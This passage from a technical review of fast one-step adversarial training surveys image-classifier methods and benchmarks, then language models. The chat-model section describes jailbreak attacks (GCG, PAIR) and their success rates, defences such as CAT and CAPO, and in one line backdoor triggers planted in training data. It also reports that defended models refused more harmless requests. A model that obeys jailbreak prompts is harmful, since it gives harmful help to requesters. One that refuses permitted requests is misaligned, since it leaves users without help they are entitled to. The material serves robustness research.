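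The table gives accuracies at 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and the training time for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. MultiGrad, a variant from the same paper, computes gradients at three random starts and perturbs only the coordinates where the gradients' signs agree.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 23.8% | 38.7% | 22.5 |
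| ZeroGrad | 47.6% | 25.1% | 39.4% | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 47.9% | 25.3% | 43.7% | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.6% | 24.5% | 42.1% | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 26.7% | 47.3% | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 26.8% | 52.1% | 124.2 |

(The random-start row uses a different step size for each dataset. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the CIFAR-100 network collapsed to 0%.)

ZeroGrad's extra 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 require almost no extra computation. Its average absolute change per coordinate was 6.5/255, between the 6.0/255 and 6.8/255 of the random start with steps of ε and 1.25ε. Both of those scored about 45%, so perturbation size alone doesn't explain ZeroGrad's gain. GradAlign is also meant to save computation, but PGD-2 training beat it on all three datasets in well under half the time. The case for GradAlign therefore depends on larger perturbation budgets, where PGD-2 training can collapse too.

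ZeroGrad also needs a different q for each dataset: 0.35 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. Golgooni and colleagues suspect that SVHN needs more zeroing because so much of each picture is background. They suggest starting with a small q and, if training collapses, returning to an earlier checkpoint and raising q. This let a CIFAR-10 network complete 100 epochs of training, but its best robust accuracy was only 42.3%.

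### Keeping outputs and losses steady

Other methods penalise the network when an attack changes its output. NuAT, from Gaurang Sriramanan's group (2021), collects the class scores for a batch of clean images in a matrix Z_c and those for the attacked versions in Z_a. In its basic form, the loss is

cross-entropy on the clean images + λ · ‖Z_c − Z_a‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Suppose that a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack changes the scores by (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for the other, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the norm is 2. If it changes both by (1, 0), they are 1.41 and 0, and the norm is 1.41. Pan describes the norm as penalising changes concentrated in a few directions, but for changes of equal total size it is lowest in exactly that case.

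NuAT is also based on the explanation that the network's function has become too uneven around the image. However, its penalty compares only two points. In the curved example, the margin is 1 at both the clean input and the FGSM point, so an output penalty would be zero despite the errors in between. NuAT starts its attack from a random point halfway to the edge of the box in every coordinate, which varies the comparison but doesn't remove this weakness.

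NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any one-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%, but among the lowest on the harder datasets, at 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be because a nuclear-norm weight that suits ten classes is far too high for a hundred. Pan used a related loss and got 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with a weight of 4.0, and about 27% with a weight of 1.25 and a stronger second penalty.

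*Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao et al., 2023) limits how much the loss can change from one epoch to the next. This targets the suddenness of the collapse without assuming a cause. The benchmark's version for the random start raised AutoAttack accuracy from 43.1% to 48.6% and reduced the standard deviation from 5.3 to 0.4 points, with no increase in training time. This seems to conflict with Pan's claim that the training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, since limiting changes in the loss should then have little effect. The original method also includes weight centralization, so the limit may not account for all of the improvement.

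### More than twenty methods under one protocol

Pan and Yao compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 with each one for 100 epochs at a perturbation size of 8/255. The table shows some of their results, with standard deviations after the AutoAttack figures and times converted to minutes.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
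| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9% | 45.94% ± 2.19 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| Random start with smooth convergence | 80.5% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 30 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
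| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

LIET, which Pan's group published in 2025, removes label information during training and so follows the label-leaking explanation.

Pan and Yao selected each checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so the 37.28% in the first row doesn't describe the end of training. By then, plain FGSM training at 8/255 would be expected to have PGD accuracy near zero, based on a decade of results. In Pan's repeat under the same protocol, training collapsed around epoch 20 of 100, so the selected checkpoint probably comes from near that point. Its clean accuracy of 69.2% also suggests that it was saved early, since Wong and colleagues got about 71% when they stopped FGSM training before the collapse.

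The figure also benefits from weight averaging, which can keep a network robust for a while after its current weights have failed. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. The plain PGD row is probably the only one without averaging, because it used 1.30 GB of memory, while PGD with averaging, plain FGSM, the random start and N-FGSM each used 1.39 GB. The difference is also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. Consistent with this reading, Pan describes the FGSM result as rescued by its average.

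Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, nearly every repair does so when compared with PGD training without averaging, which scored 44.33%. Averaging alone raised that score to 50.49%, which is the fair comparison, and no one-step method in the benchmark exceeded it. On CIFAR-100, LIET scored 26.64% and averaged PGD 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 19.88% and averaged PGD 19.77%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the PGD runs.

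One-step training can therefore come very close to PGD training at 8/255. NuAT takes 42% of the time PGD training does and loses 0.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy, while N-FGSM takes 28% and loses 2.7 points. When differences are this small, the ranking can depend on the attack used for evaluation. LIET scored higher than averaged PGD under PGD-50 (56.0% vs. 54.2%) but lower under AutoAttack.

Some methods save time but use more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each perturbation from gradients saved earlier in training, reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it used 18.6 GB of memory, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM.

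### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's own repair follows from his finding that the averaged weights usually outlast the current ones:

```
after each epoch:
    p = PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights on held-out images
    best = max(best, p)
    if best − p > 8 points, at least 3 epochs since the last reset,
       and fewer than 5 resets so far:
        current weights = averaged weights
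```

He chose 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse he saw fell by at least 9.6. A higher threshold can trigger the reset too late. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the same run reset one epoch later, after the collapse had already affected the average, and finished at 7.94%.

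The reset rule is used with a training loss that combines cross-entropy on clean images, NuAT's nuclear norm, and the squared difference between clean and attacked scores. Over four seeds, this combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This is practically the same accuracy as averaged PGD training, and training took 63 minutes instead of 117. Without the reset rule, two of four runs ended at about 7.5%.

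The details support only one of the two apparent rescues, because the rule triggered a reset in just one of the four runs. Seed 1 collapsed without the rule and reached 50.40% with it, but without a reset. Pan notes that extra measurements during training change the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse, and seed 1 seems to have avoided collapse by chance in this way. If half of all runs collapse, four runs will contain at most one collapse about 31% of the time.

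The failed seed 1 run also kept high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images until the end, so the rule would probably not have caught it. Pan calculates that four runs without a final collapse are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

A control experiment gives more convincing evidence about the reset itself. At epoch 18, Pan reset the weights of the seed that did need rescuing, without using a detector, and the run recovered to 49.99%. Replacing damaged weights with averaged ones evidently works when the average is still sound.

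With plain FGSM training, the reset rule gave 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% from averaging and checkpoint selection alone. A version that continuously pulled the weights towards their average gave 0.00%. With no limit on resets, the rule reset the network 68 times in 100 epochs. The average was drifting too, so each reset returned the network to slightly worse weights.

Pan's main runs on the harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, never triggered a reset, so their results come from the loss and its retuned penalties. They reached AutoAttack accuracies of 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, both above averaged PGD training.

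Pan is also the first author of the benchmark and of LIET, and he took every competing figure from the benchmark's released results. Using one codebase makes the comparison consistent, but any peculiarity of that code would affect every result. He also tuned his penalty weights for each dataset. A replication by another group, with more seeds, would be better evidence about the reset rule than its difference of a fraction of a point from NuAT.

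### Larger budgets and certified training

The benchmark covers only a perturbation budget of 8/255, where N-FGSM is already reliable. At larger budgets, N-FGSM collapses too. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison on CIFAR-10, GradAlign did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, but it trains slowly.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* tries a remedy from formal verification. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each input coordinate with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and carries the intervals through the network with interval arithmetic. The result limits how badly any permitted perturbation can hurt the network, so that

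loss at the attack's point ≤ highest loss in the box ≤ IBP loss.

One-step training reduces only the left-hand side, which a network can lower by masking its gradients so that the attack finds weak perturbations. Masking gradients can't lower the IBP loss, because computing it involves no attack. However, the IBP loss can greatly overestimate the worst-case loss. For example, if one unit computes u and another computes −u, for u between −0.1 and 0.1, their sum is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it allows any sum from −0.2 to 0.2.

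The paper combines the two losses in several ways:

MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs each combine the attack loss with a term based on interval bounds. MTL-IBP adds the attack loss and the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss with weights 1 − α and α, giving (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss. Exp-IBP uses the same weights as exponents and multiplies the two losses, giving (attack loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α. ForwAbs adds λ times a bound on the width of the output intervals to the attack loss.

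ForwAbs computes its bound by starting with a width of 2ε for every input and multiplying by the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer. This takes one extra forward pass, compared with about two for IBP.

Each of the three methods prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 when added to plain FGSM, both at 8/255 and at 24/255, where plain FGSM alone had lost all its robustness by the third epoch. When added to N-FGSM at 24/255, they outperformed PGD-5 training and took less time. But the settings that worked at 24/255 considerably reduced robustness at 12/255. On SVHN, adding MTL-IBP to N-FGSM caused a collapse at 12/255, although N-FGSM alone had none.

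The paper also trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs. These are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| PGD-5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
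| PGD-10 | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, ForwAbs brings one-step training from total failure to a result close to PGD-10. On CIFAR-100 it prevents the collapse but stays behind both kinds of PGD training. In a separate comparison on a deeper network, ELLE also beat the certified techniques on CIFAR-100 at every budget tested. On CIFAR-10, IBP alone, which trains without an attack, produced the most robust network at 16/255 and 24/255.

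The approach is harder to apply to deep networks because the intervals tend to widen at every layer. At the start of training, the IBP loss of the ResNet-18 variant was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks. Pure IBP training could not be used on it in the standard 30-epoch setup.

Even the best method got only 16.7% on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, where random guessing would get 10%. Golgooni and colleagues left 16/255 out of their main CIFAR-10 results because changes of that size can alter what the picture shows. Large budgets are useful for exposing a repair that has only postponed the collapse. But part of the lost accuracy there comes from pictures that have changed so much that a classifier shouldn't be expected to give the original label.

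## One-step training in language models

Developers also train language models on one-step perturbations, although most research on the method concerns image classifiers. Such training could make a model resist multi-step attacks of the same kind, make it resist changes to the words of a text, or improve its ordinary accuracy, but one of these benefits does not imply another. The experiments below measure resistance to word changes and ordinary accuracy. None of them includes a multi-step attack in the space where the one-step training took place, the test that exposed the failure in image classifiers.

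### Perturbing vectors instead of words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can only replace a token with another one. Searching over replacements takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length.

The model's first layer turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and the loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to that vector. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore added their perturbations to the word embeddings of a recurrent network. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) describes this perturbation as the result of linearising the loss around the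 embeddings, as FGSM does around an image. The budget usually limits the Euclidean length of δ, so the best perturbation for the tangent is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₂. For a gradient of (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, this gives δ = (0.06, 0.08), whereas FGSM would give (0.1, 0.1).

A single step is still weak under the Euclidean limit. FGSM is exact in the box used for images if the gradient's signs stay constant, but this condition is not enough in a ball. At a worst point on the ball's surface, the gradient must point in the same direction as the perturbation δ, so one step is exact only if the gradient points the same way at the end of the step as at the start.

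The perturbed vector usually doesn't correspond to any text. If the nearest word to "good" is 0.5 away in the embedding space and the budget is 0.1, every real substitution falls outside the ball that training covers. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) needs a decoder to turn a perturbed vector back into tokens for an actual attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that other researchers blame this mismatch for the limited success of embedding methods against real text attacks. Some later methods allow only perturbations that are mixtures of a word's synonyms.

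### Ordinary accuracy

Miyato and colleagues wanted a regulariser, a way to make a model do better on new data. They report state-of-the-art results on several text benchmarks and less overfitting during training. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) adds adversarial noise to the output embeddings of language models for the same purpose. FreeLB, which Chen Zhu's group published in 2020, takes several steps in embedding space for each weight update. But in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) group it with the work of Miyato and colleagues as mainly a method for improving generalisation.

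In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained three models that score texts: a retriever that finds relevant passages, a reranker that sorts them, and a reward model that rates chatbot answers. They call one of their methods PGD, but it takes a single gradient step from a random start in an ℓ2 ball around the token embeddings. Training minimises the sum of the clean loss and the loss after this step.

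The method raised the retriever's average benchmark score from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2. The reward model's score stayed at 63.3. Clean loss on held-out data fell for all three, although Tamber and colleagues had chosen the budget to minimise that loss. The gains are small but in the expected direction. They are not evidence of robustness, because a perturbation can be a useful regulariser even when it is far from the worst case.

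### Changed words in classifiers and scoring models

Yang and colleagues used one-step training specifically for robustness. They trained BERT, a widely used text model, on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and a question-answering task (QNLI). Their perturbation is

δ = δ⁰ + ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

with ε = 0.2 and g computed at δ⁰, a start of length at most 0.05. The start has random sizes but takes its signs from the perturbation for the same text in the previous epoch. The budget covers the whole text, so spreading it evenly over an average IMDB review of 268 words moves each word's embedding by only about 0.012.

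The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms and needs only the model's outputs. Flooding-X uses no attack during training and keeps the training loss from reaching zero.

| Training | Epochs | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Flooding-X | – | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| Five steps | 10 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
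| One step, random start | 30 | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| One step, start from previous signs | 30 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary training on all three datasets. One-step training clearly helped against TextFooler, and because that attack doesn't use gradients, gradient masking can't explain the gain. (It does rely on the model's output scores, so an extremely overconfident model could still mislead it.)

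The table does not show that one step is better than five. Yang and colleagues copied the results for the other methods from an earlier paper by different researchers. The five-step method trained for a third as many epochs so that both methods took about the same time. It also did not project its perturbations back into a ball, so their lengths may differ from those of the one-step method. Yang and colleagues think the extra epochs probably explain part of the one-step method's lead.

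They also tested GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to search over possible texts. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB, from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News and from 16.3% to 42.3% on QNLI. But on QNLI, Flooding-X reached 47.8% without training on any perturbations, so some resistance to changed words seems to come from regularisation in general.

A variant saves more time by computing a new perturbation only every second or third epoch and reusing the old one in between. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 68.8% and 64.0% respectively on IMDB, and from 62.3% to 60.4% and 60.1% on AG News. A reused perturbation was computed for earlier weights, so it is unlikely to be the worst case for the current ones. Resisting word substitutions apparently doesn't require solving the inner maximisation well, so it is a poor test of whether one step solves it.

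Tamber and colleagues found much smaller benefits. Their attacks make up to 512 edits to an irrelevant passage or a rejected chatbot answer, stopping once the model prefers it. One of these attacks, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The table shows HotFlip's success rate and average number of edits, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

| Model | No adversarial training | One embedding step | Training on HotFlip edits |
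|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16 edits) | 100% (17 edits) | 100% (18 edits) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62 edits) | 97.6% (76 edits) | 88.3% (178 edits) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94 edits) | 92.7% (123 edits) | 68.3% (258 edits) |

For the reranker and the reward model, training on real token edits helped far more than training on vectors. The choice of budget may explain part of this, since a budget that minimises clean loss may be too small for robustness. Models trained with larger budgets were generally more resistant to edits, but not reliably more resistant to attacks that insert an unrelated sentence or the search query into the text.

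### Chat models

For chat models, the main worry is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training on embedding perturbations protects against jailbreaks written in tokens. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ the start of a harmful answer. Their attack looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and their method CAT (continuous adversarial training) then minimises

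−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u),

where x_u and y_u are an ordinary prompt and its answer. The last term discourages the model from refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, drops that term and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model. Both methods limit the perturbation of each token's embedding separately, and both normally take ten steps.

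Ten-step training often transfers well to attacks in tokens. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) repeated CAT on the chat model Zephyr-7B in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, and the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 85.6% to 7.5%. But in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments on Phi-3-Mini, PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, still succeeded 40% of the time after CAT. The proportion of a set of harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 65%.

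In 2024, Stephen Casper's group published latent adversarial training, a related method that perturbs the hidden layers instead of the embeddings. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its attack does not target a particular harmful output, and the method sometimes helped models forget triggers planted in their training data. Neither these results nor those for ten-step CAT show how well one-step training would work.

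Xhonneux and colleagues varied the number of steps in one small experiment. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using CAPO with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 and a single step of that size. They tested it with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request. The table shows this result alongside their figures for ten steps and for the same training without any attack. MMLU and ARC-Easy are question-answering benchmarks.

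| Training of Gemma | GCG success | Prompts broken, of 40 | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28 | 38.9 | 71.4 |
| CAPO without an attack | 67.5% | 27 | 38.8 | 80.8 |
| CAPO, one step | 7.5% | 3 | 36.4 | 66.8 |
| CAPO, ten steps | 17.5% | 7 | 37.5 | 68.8 |

The perturbations clearly matter, since fine-tuning without them barely changed GCG's success rate. One step was enough, though it reduced ordinary accuracy slightly more. Its apparent advantage over ten steps is only four prompts, and retraining alone can produce a difference nearly that large. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 15% of prompts against the published CAT version of Zephyr and on 22.5% against the version they trained themselves with the same method, a difference of three prompts out of 40.

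There is also less reason to use one step here than in image training, because PGD is already the faster option for chat models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) calls it fast. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, and 20 for each example made with ten embedding steps. By their formulas, using one step instead of ten would cut total computation to a quarter for CAPO but only to about half for CAT, because most of CAT's training examples are ordinary conversations that need no attack.

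### The missing test

Yang et al., Tamber et al. and Xhonneux et al. each trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on one-step embedding perturbations. None reports testing the resulting models against a multi-step embedding attack with the perturbation budget used in training, so their results can't show whether one-step training fails in language models as it does in image classifiers.

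Indirect evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that they had the same sign in more than 90% of coordinates. If every coordinate moved by the same amount, their cosine similarity would be at least 0.8, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues measured. One step therefore looks like a good approximation of multiple steps for BERT. But Yang and colleagues tested models with ordinary or multi-step training, and one-step training could itself destroy the agreement, as it did in Pan's image classifier.

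One-step attacks on chat models are much weaker than ten-step attacks. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) attacked the embeddings of three chat models that had not undergone one-step adversarial training. Going from one step to ten raised the success rate from 12.6% to 35.6% on Qwen3-4B, from 24.5% to 72.1% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 18.6% to 49.3% on Llama-2-7B. A random start did not make the one-step attack stronger. One-step training of such models would therefore begin with a poor approximation of the inner maximum, whereas the image classifiers that later collapsed had begun with a good one.

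Xhonneux and colleagues did check their main models for masked gradients. An embedding attack with an unlimited perturbation budget broke all of them, as it should. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could replace GCG in evaluations. Their p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation of that size would have with only four data points. Those models differed in budget and other settings but not in the number of attack steps, so the correlation might not hold for a model whose gradients one-step training has distorted.

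None of the three groups reports catastrophic overfitting. Yang and colleagues found that robustness to TextFooler declined slightly on IMDB after 30 epochs, which they attribute to perturbations that had become too similar. This slight decline is unlike the sudden fall to zero in image classifiers, but TextFooler changes words, so testing with it might not reveal such a fall in the embedding space. In the experiments on chat models, training may have been too short for catastrophic overfitting to appear. Ten-step CAPO training lasted 360 weight updates, while the image classifiers usually collapsed after several thousand.

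A weakness to embedding attacks may do little harm in a model that accepts only text through a website, because users can't submit vectors. It matters more when attackers have the weights, or when the model also accepts images, whose pixels an attacker can change almost continuously. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on attacks in discrete text leaves multimodal models too weak against noisy images. Its method trains on multi-step embedding perturbations placed before and after the request.

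A direct test would be to train the same model with one step and with ten, using the same budget and number of updates, and attack both versions throughout training with many embedding steps and several restarts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before a collapse in image classifiers, a few of the training perturbations lower the loss they were meant to raise. Developers could check for this warning sign in a language model using only the loss on each example before and after the attack step.
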